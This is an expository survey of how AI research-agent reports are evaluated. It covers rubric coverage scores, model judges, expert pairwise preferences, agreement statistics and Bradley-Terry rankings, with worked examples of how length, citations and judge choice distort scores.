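# Measuring the Quality and Information Density of AI Research Reports Beyond Checklist Coverage

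## What a coverage score counts

A research agent is an AI system that answers a question by searching for sources over many steps and then writing a report that cites them. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity each offer one under the name Deep Research. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured an average report length of about 7,500 words for Google's agent, 6,300 for OpenAI's and 1,800 for Perplexity's. Few evaluators can afford to pay people to read every report. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), paid experts took 45 to 50 minutes to rank each set of three reports on the same question.

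Most evaluators have a language model grade reports against a checklist. The coverage score is the weighted share of the checklist that a report meets. An agent can raise that share by writing more, but the longer report may be no more useful to its reader, and may even be less useful. Researchers have tested whether a higher score reflects a better report by asking experts which reports they prefer, relating scores to length, counting claims per unit of text, and having judges compare reports side by side. All of these tests depend on what the score counts.

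### Writing and marking a rubric

A rubric is the checklist for one question, and each requirement on it is a rubric item. *ResearcherBench* (Xu, Lu et al., 2025) collects 65 open questions in AI research from laboratory discussions, interviews and scientific forums. For each question, a language model extracted key insights from the original discussion and related literature. Domain experts checked and supplemented this material, and annotators with training in AI turned it into rubric items. One researcher drafted each rubric and a second reviewed it. Annotators had to phrase each item so that a report clearly passes or fails it, avoid overlap between items, and weight each one 3 if it is core to the question, 2 if it adds depth, or 1 if it is nice to have. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) counts 931 items across the 65 rubrics, about 14 per question.

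A model judge, meaning a language model that grades or compares reports, then marks the items one at a time. Xu and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini. For each item, the judge receives the question, the item, its weight and the report, and answers yes or no with a short justification. A report can make the point in different words and still get a yes, but it gets a no if it only partly makes the point. The judge does not receive the sources the report cites.

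The coverage score is then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of item $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the report meets the item and 0 if it does not.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch RewardBench*, illustrate this with a question about how to make language models better at reasoning over long texts. Their four items are changes to model architecture (weight 0.30), training strategies (0.25), strategies at the time of use, such as retrieving relevant passages (0.25), and evaluation methods (0.20). A report that covers everything except the third item scores

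$$\frac{0.30 + 0.25 + 0 + 0.20}{0.30 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.20} = 0.75$$

Real rubrics use the whole-number weights. Liu and colleagues also print the marks for a nine-item rubric on whether small language models gain more from reinforcement learning or from distillation (training on a larger model's outputs). The weights sum to 18, so one report, which meets five items with a total weight of 10, scores 0.556, and the other, which meets three items with a total weight of 6, scores 0.333. Counting the items without weights gives the same scores, since the reports meet five and three of the nine items.

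The choice of judge matters more. Rao and Callison-Burch regraded the ResearcherBench items with two newer models as judges. OpenAI's agent, which had scored 0.703 in the original study, scored 0.620 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.771 with Gemini 3 Flash. A coverage score depends on the judge as well as the report, so it makes little sense to compare scores from different judges.

Items can also be graded on a scale instead of marked yes or no. *Dr.Credit* (2026) describes an evaluation with five levels per item, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The judge in *CompareDR* (2026) scores each item from 1 to 5 against a written description of every level. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale of 1 to 10. All of these scales give credit for a half-made point, but they require the judge to make finer distinctions.

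### ResearchRubrics, an expert-written set

ResearchRubrics has 101 questions and 2,593 rubric items, with 20 to 43 items per question. The questions range from technical documentation to consumer research and history. Sharma and colleagues put more than 2,800 hours of human labour into it. They let no language model write or suggest an item because they worried that people who only review a model's draft stay too close to it.

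Three people worked on each question. The first wrote the question and a draft rubric, the second sent back comments until both were satisfied, and the third did a final independent review. Sharma and colleagues call all three "experts", meaning people with a strong science or engineering background who are good at designing and evaluating tasks. They did not recruit a specialist for each question, but participants worked only on subjects they knew.

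The items fall into six categories: points the question explicitly asks for, points it only implies, synthesis across sources, use of references, quality of communication, and following instructions. For example, if a question asks only for an explanation of a medical treatment, the side effects are an implied point because a well-informed reader expects to find them.

Weights run from −5 to +5. Items weighted ±4 or ±5 are mandatory, and the rest are optional. A negative item describes a fault, such as a factual error, irrelevance or verbosity, and a report that has the fault loses points. The judge marks each item as satisfied (1), partly satisfied (0.5) or not satisfied (0), and the score is the weighted sum divided by the sum of only the positive weights. Suppose a rubric has items weighted 5, 3 and −2. A report that satisfies the first, partly satisfies the second and has the fault described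 in the third scores (5 + 1.5 − 2) / 8, or about 0.56.

Partial credit raises the totals noticeably. Google's agent, the best of the three that Sharma and colleagues tested, scored 0.677 when they marked items on three levels and 0.615 when they counted every partly satisfied item as a failure.

### What the formula leaves out

In an invented example, a homeowner asks whether to replace the gas boiler in an old house with a heat pump. The rubric has three items: the report advises insulating the house first (weight 3), explains why a heat pump is less efficient in a house that loses heat quickly (weight 2), and says that running costs depend on the price of electricity relative to gas (weight 2). Here is one answer.

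> It's better to insulate an old house before installing a heat pump. An old house loses heat quickly, so its radiators must run hotter, and a heat pump uses more electricity per unit of heat to produce hotter water. Whether the heat pump costs less to run than a gas boiler after insulation depends on the price of electricity relative to gas.

And here is another.

> Heating is an important consideration for many households, and heat pumps have attracted growing interest in recent years. They can also cool a house in summer, and they work by burning a refrigerant. The price of electricity relative to gas is a key factor in whether a heat pump costs less to run than a gas boiler. Many factors affect running costs, and energy prices are among the most important of them. Radiators come in several designs, including column and panel models. In an old house that loses heat quickly, radiators must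 run hotter, and a heat pump uses more electricity for each unit of heat when it has to produce hotter water. Homeowners should therefore keep relative energy prices in mind. Overall, homeowners may wish to weigh a range of options, and they should insulate the house first.

Both passages meet all three items, so both score 7/7, or 1. The first has 53 words and the second 139, so the second has a lower density. Density is the number of items met, or of supported claims, per token (a word or part of a word). The coverage formula has no term for length or repetition, so the item on energy prices counts once even though the second passage brings them up three times. The sentence about radiator designs is irrelevant to the question. The claim that heat pumps burn refrigerant is false, but it doesn't lower the score because no item concerns how heat pumps work.

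The reasoning is also worse. The second passage includes the points that a leaky house needs hotter radiators and, later, that the owner should insulate, but it never gives the first as the reason for the second. The advice the householder wanted doesn't appear until the last six words.

Padding can also raise a coverage score. If all the weights are positive and the judge marks consistently, extra text can turn a criterion's 0 into a 1 but not the reverse. This gives an agent an incentive to add text when the rubric's contents are uncertain. In the ResearchRubrics data, longer reports did tend to score somewhat higher.

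Rubric authors can close some of these gaps by writing items for them. ResearchRubrics tries to do this with negative items. *Dr. Bench* (2025) has a general checklist that gives a report two points for avoiding "information dumping", the same number as for having an introduction, a body and a conclusion. *DEER* (2025) labels every item as either coverage or quality. Added items help only with faults that the rubric authors foresaw, and each is still one of many in the total score.

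Other work uses coverage to measure content and measures the rest separately. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) scores coverage, factual accuracy and presentation separately, while *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) treats redundancy as its own dimension. Hwang and colleagues study a benchmark whose measures include the share of paragraphs that directly address the question. An early look at the reports had suggested that research agents stray off topic more often than they make things up.

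### Why evaluators still use it

A coverage score detects omissions, which a fact check cannot detect because it examines only the statements a report makes.

ResearcherBench has two factual measures, and neither penalizes a report for omitting an important point. Faithfulness is the share of cited claims that their source supports, and groundedness is the share of all claims in the report that have a citation. Both denominators come from the report itself, so a report with a single, correctly cited claim would score 1 on each. The coverage score's denominator comes from a rubric written without reference to the particular report, so omitting an important point lowers the score.

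Coverage and faithfulness scores can differ widely for the same system, so neither can replace the other. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4o Search Preview, a model with web search but no dedicated research procedure, tied for the best faithfulness (0.86) and had the lowest coverage (0.36). What it cited was mostly sound, but it left out most of what the experts wanted. OpenAI's agent had the highest coverage (0.70) but cited sources for only 34% of its claims.

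### Pointwise scoring and pairwise comparison

A coverage score is a form of pointwise scoring, in which the judge grades each report by itself and the evaluator compares the grades afterwards. In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two reports on the same question and decides which is better or declares a tie.

Hwang and colleagues explain that evaluators favour pairwise comparison when people do the judging because readers do not have to learn and apply a definition for every criterion, and because research questions often have no single correct answer to grade against. The method takes more work as the number of reports grows, since ten reports need ten pointwise gradings but 45 comparisons to cover every pair. It also does not show whether the winning report is good.

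Evaluators often use one method to check the other. Lv and colleagues had experts choose between two reports on each of more than 5,000 questions, then counted a rubric as right when the preferred report had the higher weighted score. Testing an evaluation method in this way, usually against human judgments, is called meta-evaluation.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure for a meta-evaluation is the agreement rate, the share of report pairs for which two judges, human or model, choose the same report. Experts disagree with one another often enough that 100% is not a realistic target for a model judge.

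Two judges who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. Suppose two judges each mark 80 of 100 rubric items as met, and give the same mark on 80 items. The agreement expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32, or 0.375. Rao and Callison-Burch's two judges agreed on 78.5% of the ResearcherBench marks, but their kappa was 0.53.

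Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more judges by averaging agreement over all pairs. If three judges choose between reports A and B on four questions and vote AAA, BBB, AAB and ABB, the average pairwise agreement is 0.67. Chance agreement is 0.5, since A and B get six votes each, so kappa is 0.33.

Pearson correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. If reports of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens have coverage scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6, the correlation between length and score is 0.5. Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair. It is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. If experts rank four agents A, B, C, D and a rubric ranks them A, C, B, D, five of the six pairs match, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Hwang and colleagues use a variant, tau-b, that adjusts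 for ties.

Any of these can describe averages or individual reports, and the two can differ sharply. At the system level, an evaluator averages each agent's scores over many questions and compares those averages with the averaged human judgments. At the instance level, the evaluator compares scores with human judgments question by question. Suppose agent X has coverage scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6 on four questions and agent Y has 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7, while experts prefer Y on the second question and X on the other three. X has the higher average coverage, 0.70 to 0.60, and experts prefer it overall, so coverage and the experts agree at the system level, but at the instance level they agree only on the first question.

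## What expert readers prefer when they compare reports

A meta-evaluation checks a score against human judgments, so its result depends on who made those judgments, what they saw and how often they agreed.

### Sixteen experts and 5,651 pairs

Lv and colleagues had experts pick the report they preferred in each of 5,651 pairs. They first linked entities from web pages into chains. A language model turned each chain into a question, and OpenAI's GPT-5 reworded it as a user might. Agents built on language models such as DeepSeek V3.1 and Tongyi-DeepResearch wrote several reports per question. Human reviewers and a model threw out reports with obvious factual errors, disorganised citations or facts strung together without reasoning, then kept the best two. The experts were choosing between two decent reports, which is harder than telling a good report from a bad one.

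All 16 experts had at least a master's degree and had shown in an interview that they could read long analytical texts critically in Chinese and English. They were skilled readers more than subject specialists, but they could return a pair if the subject was unfamiliar. Before starting, each expert judged 20 practice pairs and had to match at least 80% of the researchers' earlier decisions.

At least three experts judged each pair. They saw the reports side by side in random order, with headings and citations intact and the agents' names removed. They had to read both in full, choose one and briefly explain why. Unlike reviewers in *CompareDR*, they could not declare a tie. If one report was better in some ways and worse in others, experts gave priority to whether it answered the question, then to usefulness, then to completeness, which a coverage score measures most directly, and finally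 to coherence.

The instructions also listed several biases to avoid. Experts were to penalize padding, repetition and off-topic material, even if the report looked thorough. Headings, bold text and bullet points mattered only if they made the report more coherent or fitted what the question asked for. Experts were to check whether citations were relevant and supported the surrounding claims, instead of counting them.

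It's hard to know how well the experts could follow that last instruction. Lv and colleagues encouraged them to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair of reports. At 250 words a minute, a person can read 3,750 words in 15 minutes, so unless the reports were short, experts who read both in full had little time to open the sources.

Two experts comparing the same pair of reports chose the same one 71.4% of the time, and all three experts agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. With chance agreement at 50%, Fleiss' kappa is 0.428 (95% confidence interval 0.412 to 0.444), which statisticians conventionally call moderate agreement.

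*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) recommends analysing where annotators disagree as well as reporting a confidence interval. In the study by Lv and colleagues, kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation, 0.476 for science and technology, 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. If chance agreement is 50% in every subject, two experts chose the same report about 75% of the time in law and 67% in the arts. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to law being easier to verify and the arts being more subjective.

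Readers without this training might agree less. Lv and colleagues mixed pairs of reports with known answers into the experts' work, paused any expert who scored below 80% on them, and reviewed batches where agreement between experts (kappa) was below 0.4. These checks catch careless reading, but they also push the experts towards the researchers' view of a good report.

### Training a rubric generator on the choices

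The ResearchRubrics checklists took about 28 hours of human labour per question. Choosing between two reports takes minutes, but you can't tell from a choice what a report on a new question should contain. Lv and colleagues therefore used the choices to train a rubric generator, a language model that writes a weighted rubric for a given question.

For each training question, the generator writes eight candidate rubrics without seeing the reports. A model judge rates both reports from 1 to 10 on every item in a candidate rubric, and each report's score is the weighted average of its ratings. The candidate gets +1 if the report the experts chose has the higher score, and −1 otherwise. Another model call adds 0 to 4 points for the rubric's quality, and a candidate in the wrong file format loses a point. Training then makes the generator more likely to write the candidates with above-average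 totals and less likely to write the others.

Suppose a candidate has an item on answering the question (weight 5) and an item on background (weight 3). After rescaling to between 0 and 1, the chosen report has ratings of 0.8 and 0.4, and the rejected report has 0.6 and 0.7. Their scores are

$$\frac{5 \times 0.8 + 3 \times 0.4}{8} = 0.65 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{5 \times 0.6 + 3 \times 0.7}{8} \approx 0.64$$

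so the candidate earns +1. If the weights were swapped, the scores would be 0.55 and 0.66, and it would earn −1. The generator can thus learn what to weight heavily as well as what to include.

Lv and colleagues held back a tenth of the questions, about 565 pairs, and counted how often each method picked the report that most experts had chosen. In the table below, "Qwen" refers to Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba.

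| Method | Held-out pairs matched |
|---|---|
| One general rubric, written by people, for all questions | 48.8% |
| Rubrics from Qwen before training | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 choosing between the reports directly | 59.9% |
| Rubrics from GPT-5 | 60.8% |
| Rubrics from Qwen, trained on rubric-quality ratings | 61.5% |
| Rubrics from Qwen, trained on expert choices | 64.8% |
| Rubrics from Qwen, trained on both | 65.7% |

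The general rubric matched expert choices no better than chance. Rubrics written for each question did better, and most of the further gain came from training on expert choices. With 565 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the 0.9-point difference between the last two rows could easily be chance. The trained generator's lead of nearly five points over GPT-5's rubrics is more convincing, although a firm test would compare the two pair by pair.

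Lv and colleagues also used the rubrics to train a research agent. It scored 49.3 on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research questions, compared with 43.4 for the same agent trained with GPT-5's rubrics. A model judge assigns these scores, so the gain doesn't show that people would prefer the reports.

### Whether human agreement is a ceiling

Lv and colleagues compare the trained generator's exact figure, 65.68%, with the 71.4% agreement between experts. They call 71.4% a practical upper bound and conclude that the generator closes most of the gap to it. However, 71.4% is how often two individual experts agree, while the held-out labels are majority votes among three. A majority is usually more reliable than one person, so a very good evaluator could match the labels more than 71.4% of the time.

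How much more often depends on why the experts disagree. Suppose 42.8% of the pairs have a clear winner that every expert picks, and the experts choose at random on the rest. Two experts would then agree on 0.428 + 0.572 × 0.5, or 71.4%, of the pairs. The best possible evaluator would match an expert on every clear pair and half of the others, which is also 71.4%.

Now suppose instead that every pair has a better report and each expert independently picks it 82.7% of the time. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

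$$0.827^2 + 0.173^2 \approx 0.714$$

The majority of three experts is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.827^3 + 3 \times 0.827^2 \times 0.173 \approx 0.92$$

An evaluator that always picked the better report would match 92% of the labels. Both scenarios give the same agreement between pairs of experts and the same share of unanimous votes, so we can't tell from the published totals which is closer to the truth. If experts vote independently, the ceiling on an evaluator's match rate could be as low as 71% or as high as 92%. The difference between law and the arts suggests that some pairs of reports have a clearer winner than others, which would put the ceiling somewhere in between. The generator could be anywhere from 6 to 26 points below it.

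Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) use simulations to argue the claim in their title, *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that work with images as well as text, provides an example. Twelve experts judged pairs of reports, with three experts per pair, and agreed with one another 69.8% of the time. The benchmark's automatic evaluator matched their majority choice 73.5% of the time. This doesn't necessarily make it a better judge than the experts, because matching a majority is easier than matching another individual.

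Reporting accuracy separately for unanimous and divided pairs would be more informative than reporting only the overall figure. If the rubric generator did no better than chance on the 42.2% of pairs where experts were divided, it must have been correct on about 77% of the unanimous ones. Another evaluator with the same overall accuracy could make more errors on the unanimous pairs, where errors are more serious because the answer is clearest.

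Agreement also depends on which reports people compare and which answers they can give. Lv and colleagues deliberately kept pairs of similar quality, which probably lowered their agreement figure. Hwang and colleagues found 55.0% agreement among their experts, but they allowed ties, and chance agreement is below 50% when a tie is a third option. An evaluator's accuracy is therefore meaningful only when compared with human agreement on the same pairs, with the same answer options.

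### Turning votes into scores

When there are several agents, evaluators want a ranking as well as a list of winners. They usually get it from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each agent a strength $s$ and assumes that agent $i$ beats agent $j$ with probability

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. Suppose readers prefer A to B in 20 of 30 comparisons, B to C in 20 of 30, and A to C in 12 of 15. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C fit exactly, since 4/(4 + 2) and 2/(2 + 1) are both two thirds and 4/(4 + 1) is 80%. The model would predict that A beats C 80% of the time even if readers had never compared the two. This lets an evaluator rank many agents without comparing every pair equally often.

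Evaluators often convert strengths to the scale of chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Doubling a report's strength adds about 120 points. If A is twice as strong as B, B is twice as strong as C, and C has 1,000 points, then B has about 1,120 and A about 1,241.

The model cannot represent a tie or a cycle, in which readers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collects votes through a site where researchers compare answers to scientific questions. To handle ties, it copies every vote, then counts half of the tied votes as wins for the first answer and half as wins for the second. The model averages cycles away, so a ranking can look orderly even if the preferences behind it are cyclic.

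*Deep Research Comparator* (2025) applies the model to research agents. Seventeen university students and industry researchers submitted their own questions, watched two anonymous agents work, and voted for one of the finished reports. They compared three agents on 176 questions. GPT Researcher, an open-source agent, scored 1,135 points, and Perplexity's agent scored 1,087. The baseline, a simple agent built for the study on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, was fixed at 1,000.

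On the chess rating scale, GPT Researcher should win about 69% of comparisons against the baseline and 57% against Perplexity. The 176 questions allow about 60 votes per pair of agents, so a 57% win rate is roughly 34 votes to 26. Sixty flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly more than a third of the time, so the order of the top two agents is uncertain.

The participants also voted on four fixed questions, and the votes show how much they agreed. They preferred GPT Researcher to Perplexity on all four, by margins from 75–25 to 100–0. But they split evenly between GPT Researcher and the baseline on three questions, and 60–40 on the other. The paper suggests that there were too few questions and the agents were too similar in quality for people to make fine distinctions.

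Participants could also vote individual steps of an agent's work up or down. GPT Researcher ranked first for its reports but last for its steps, which got 75% upvotes compared with about 90% for each of the other agents. According to the paper, this is probably because GPT Researcher runs several processes at once and displays terse, loosely ordered messages, while the baseline displays its reasoning in detail. If so, the votes on steps reflected how each agent displayed its work at least as much as the quality of its research.

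They could mark passages in the reports in the same way. The paper's table of votes on steps and passages seems to have its column headings swapped, because the percentages it gives for steps can only be calculated from the counts it labels as passages. If so, 79% of the votes on the baseline's passages were upvotes, compared with 89% for GPT Researcher and 90% for Perplexity. Unlike the votes on steps, these votes agree with the ranking, which placed the baseline's reports as the weakest.

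### Features that predict a preference

Votes don't include readers' reasons, but a statistical model can test which features of an answer go with winning. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) combined existing datasets, rather than recruiting readers, to assemble 1.3 million preferences between answers to 300,000 questions that need a detailed explanation. The largest of these datasets comes from Reddit and Stack Exchange, and counts one comment as preferred to another if it has a higher score despite being posted later. The answers are mostly much shorter than research reports and have no systematic citations, so the results bear only indirectly on research agents.

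Jahan and colleagues scored the answers in a sample of 5,074 pairs on nine features and fitted a logistic regression. This model multiplies the difference between two answers on each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability that readers prefer the first answer. The fitted weights were as follows.

| Feature | How they measured it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Language model | 0.591 |
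| Completeness | Language model | 0.407 |
| Conciseness | Share of words that carry content | 0.175 |
| Use of examples | Language model | 0.121 |
| Fluency | Language model | 0.092 |
| Factuality | Language model checking verifiable claims | 0.052 |
| Specificity | Trained classifier | 0.042 |
| Grammar | Grammar checker | −0.038 |
| Relevance | Language model | −0.308 |

If two answers are otherwise equal, the one that scores a point higher for coherence on a five-point scale has a 64% chance of being preferred. The same lead in factuality gives a 51% chance. Completeness, the feature most like coverage, matters a good deal but less than coherence, and a coverage score hardly measures coherence.

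Factuality may have a low weight because readers don't check facts, because the two answers are usually about equally accurate, or because the automatic check is too noisy to pick up a real difference. The negative weight on relevance is also hard to interpret. Jahan and colleagues suggest that long-winded answers may score high on relevance but still lose. The weight may also be an artefact, since a language model scored relevance, coherence and completeness, and a regression can give odd weights to correlated features.

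The regression, a weighted sum of nine numbers, picked the answer people preferred in 68.3% of test pairs. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which read the answers and chose directly, picked it in 69.4%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The regression depends on language models for six of its nine numbers, so it can inherit their biases.

Jahan and colleagues also looked for length bias in the model judges. When GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice, it picked the longer answer 248 times and the shorter one 171 times. The gap was similar for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (248 to 184) and smaller for Meta's Llama 4 Scout (232 to 199). The judges were also sometimes inconsistent across three answers, preferring A to B and B to C, but C to A. GPT-4o did this in 4.7% of the sets tested, and Gemini in 15.3%.

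### Citations and appearance

For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a public site where people asked a question, read cited answers from two anonymous models with web search, and voted. They collected 12,652 votes in seven weeks. The voters knew what they needed because the questions were their own, but nobody trained them or told them to ignore length. The answers were short, averaging 168 words for factual lookups and 393 for analysis.

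To find out what voters favoured, Miroyan and colleagues added the differences in length and citations between the two answers to a Bradley-Terry model. A positive coefficient means that, among otherwise similar models, the answer with more of a feature tends to win. The coefficient for length was 0.334, so a one-unit difference in length on the study's normalised scale multiplies the longer answer's odds of winning by $e^{0.334}$, or 1.40, which raises a 50% chance to 58%. For factual lookups the coefficient was 0.156, so people favoured length less when they wanted a single fact.

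The number of citations had a coefficient of 0.209. Miroyan and colleagues then took about 800 conversations, split the answers into claims, and had a language model check each cited page. Citations that supported their claim had a coefficient of 0.285, almost the same as the 0.273 for irrelevant ones. The number of citations that contradicted their claim had no significant effect. Voters apparently favored answers for having citations, without checking whether the cited pages supported the claims.

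These are correlations, as Miroyan and colleagues stress. An answer with more claims has more room for citations of every kind, so people may prefer answers with irrelevant citations partly because those answers contain more content. A controlled test would show people the same answer with and without the irrelevant citations.

Three experts judged 100 of the pairs and agreed with the original voters 68% of the time, excluding ties, so the votes were not random. The experts in Lv and colleagues' study agreed with each other at a similar rate, 71.4%, but that doesn't mean the two groups value the same things. People can agree because they all recognise the better answer, or because a long list of references impresses them all.

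Majority votes and averages cancel out disagreements that go in different directions, but they don't remove a preference that most readers share. In *MMDeepResearch-Bench*, a model judge with a plain prompt matched only 61.2% of the experts' majority choices, yet its average scores for whole systems correlated at 0.93 with the experts'. That correlation could come from a shared sense of quality, or partly from a shared preference for longer reports.

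Evaluators can limit the effect of appearance before experts vote or when analyzing the votes. Zhao and colleagues give both AI models the same 30 passages from the literature and strip the formatting from their answers, so differences in search quality or formatting can't affect the vote. They also add terms for features such as length to the Bradley-Terry model, to separate the effect of those features from the strength of each AI model. The same analysis of Lv and colleagues' 5,651 pairs would test whether telling experts to ignore length and citation counts was enough. If it wasn't, rubrics trained on the experts' choices could also reward length and citation counts.

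## How well rubric scores match expert judgments

A rubric score can substitute for expert readers only if it tends to be higher for the report they prefer. Hwang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI tested one such score and collected enough detail to separate coverage from the rest of the score.

### The test of ScholarQA-CS2

ScholarQA-CS2 is a benchmark of 200 computer science questions from real users. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model judges each report on four measures, and the final score is their average. Answer recall measures coverage. The other three are answer relevance (the share of paragraphs that address the question), citation precision (the share of citations that support their claims) and citation recall (the share of claims that their citations fully support).

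A language model also writes the rubrics, by extracting important points from a pool of reports and merging them. The items cover content but not structure or clarity. In a side test on 25 questions, experts ranked these rubrics against two alternatives. The pooled rubrics won 70% of their comparisons, while rubrics that a model wrote without the pool won 40% and rubrics that people wrote won 28%. Poor rubrics are therefore unlikely to explain the results of the main test.

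Hwang and colleagues used five experts, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree. For each question, the experts read reports from three of six systems and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. They used their own idea of a good report, whereas Lv and colleagues had told their experts what to prioritize. Ranking three reports gives three pairwise comparisons, so the 200 questions produced 600 pairs, each judged by two experts. Scores rarely tie exactly, so Hwang and colleagues treated two scores as tied if they differed by less than a threshold, which they set so that ties were about as common in the scores as in the experts' rankings.

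| Measure | All pairs | Pairs where experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two experts | 55.0% | 100% |
| Agreement between score and experts | 51.6% | 62.4% |
| Kendall's tau-b, system level | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Kendall's tau-b, instance level | 0.25 | 0.36 |

Hwang and colleagues point out that the score matches an expert nearly as often as another expert does (51.6% versus 55.0%). But the last column shows that when both experts gave the same verdict, the score gave a different one 37.6% of the time. Disagreement between the experts can't explain these errors, though some are ties rather than reversals.

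### Coverage and preference

Each of the four measures matched the experts' preferences less often than the average of all four.

| Measure | All pairs | Pairs where experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer recall (coverage) | 47.3% | 54.3% |
| Citation precision | 42.3% | 59.0% |
| Citation recall | 41.9% | 58.4% |
| Answer relevance | 34.5% | 35.2% |
| Average of the four | 51.6% | 62.4% |

Coverage matches the experts' judgments more often than a random guess among win, loss and tie, which would be right about a third of the time. Over all pairs, it is the best single measure. The citation measures did slightly better on the pairs where the experts agreed, but there are only about 330 of these, so the difference could be chance.

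Coverage scores might match expert preferences poorly because the judge marks coverage badly, or because experts want something other than coverage. To find out which, Hwang and colleagues had experts assess reports on each measure before choosing a favourite. The experts rated on a five-point scale how fully a report covered what they expected, flagged irrelevant passages, and checked the citations for five to eight central claims. In one setting, four experts judged reports on 20 questions in or near their own fields. In the other, all five judged reports on 25 questions they had written about topics they knew intimately.

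| Comparison with the judge's coverage score | Questions in or near the expert's field | Questions the expert wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's overall preference | 25.0% (tau-b 0.00) | 25.3% (tau-b 0.09) |
| Expert's own coverage rating | 58.3% (tau-b 0.49) | 60.0% (tau-b 0.21) |

The judge and the experts agreed somewhat about which report covered more, but the judge's coverage scores were almost unrelated to which report the same experts preferred. Scoring coverage more accurately would therefore not be enough to make it a good measure of overall quality.

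These settings have only 60 and 75 pairs, so each percentage has a margin of error of at least ten points. The 47.3% from the larger test is less discouraging. When Hwang and colleagues repeated that test with six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, coverage matched the experts in 45% to 49% of pairs, with a tau-b between 0.10 and 0.17. The relationship between coverage and preference is weak but probably real, and changing the judge barely strengthens it.

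The experts also disagreed about what makes a report good. One expert's preferences most closely followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage. Another put much more weight on whether citations supported the claims, so no fixed set of weights could match both experts.

### Fact coverage and users' votes

*Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) compared coverage with a much larger set of preferences, using 5,103 single-question comparisons from Search Arena, a public site where people vote on short cited answers. For each question, GPT-4.1 read both answers, along with excerpts from the web pages behind them, and listed the facts, or "nuggets", that a good answer should contain. There were about 12.5 nuggets per question on average. The model then checked which nuggets each answer supported, fully or partly. The answer with the higher share won,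 and a difference of 0.07 or less counted as a tie.

The nugget score matched voters' preference in 54.7% of cases where they preferred the first answer and 52.5% of cases where they preferred the second. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues consider this a strong result for a single factor, since voters may also care about fluency, layout and citations.

The percentages look low partly because the nugget score often produced a tie. Of the 3,475 votes with a winner, the score matched 1,862, favoured the other answer in 817, and tied in 796. It therefore matched the voters 70% of the time when it separated the answers. GPT-4.1, choosing between the answers directly, matched 2,298 votes and reversed 1,102, so it matched the voters 68% of the time when it picked a winner. It matched more votes overall because it almost never declared a tie. Comparing the two percentages slightly favours the nugget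 score, because its 70% excludes the pairs with the closest scores.

Agreement between nugget scores and user preferences was highest on questions that need a lot of factual knowledge, at 58.8% and 55.7%. Users most often preferred the answer with the lower nugget score when the question was ambiguous. One user typed only "Potatoes" and preferred an answer about varieties and cooking methods to a higher-scoring one about history and nutritional value. Most questions for research agents are more specific, so coverage may match preferences better on them, although Search Arena's answers are far shorter than research reports.

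Answer length could account for part of the agreement. Miroyan and colleagues found that votes in this dataset favour longer answers, which usually contain more facts. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues did not hold length constant. They also took some of the nuggets from the answers, so a longer answer could contribute more items to the checklist used to grade it. When they took nuggets only from the two answers and not from web pages, agreement barely changed (54.8% and 52.4%). A checklist made this way cannot penalise either answer for a fact that both omit.

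### How weak scores can produce sound rankings

In the ScholarQA-CS2 test, the score ranked systems better than it ranked individual reports. Averaging can cause this. Suppose agent X writes a better report than agent Y on every question, and the score is higher for the better report 60% of the time, independently from one question to the next. On a single question, the score is wrong 40% of the time. Over 100 questions, the chance that it favours X on more than half is

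$$\sum_{k=51}^{100} \binom{100}{k}\, 0.6^k\, 0.4^{100-k} \approx 0.97$$

The chance is 85% with 25 questions and 73% with nine. An evaluator can therefore reliably rank two agents and still have little idea which of two particular reports is better.

The calculation is optimistic because the better agent rarely writes the better report on every question. If X writes the better report on only 70% of the questions, it gets the higher score on 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 54%, of them. The chance that X scores higher on a majority of 100 questions then falls to about 76%.

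Errors also need to be independent. If the judge gives Y's reports extra credit for something readers don't value, it might score the better report higher only 40% of the time. Over 100 questions, the wrong agent would then come out ahead with about 97% probability.

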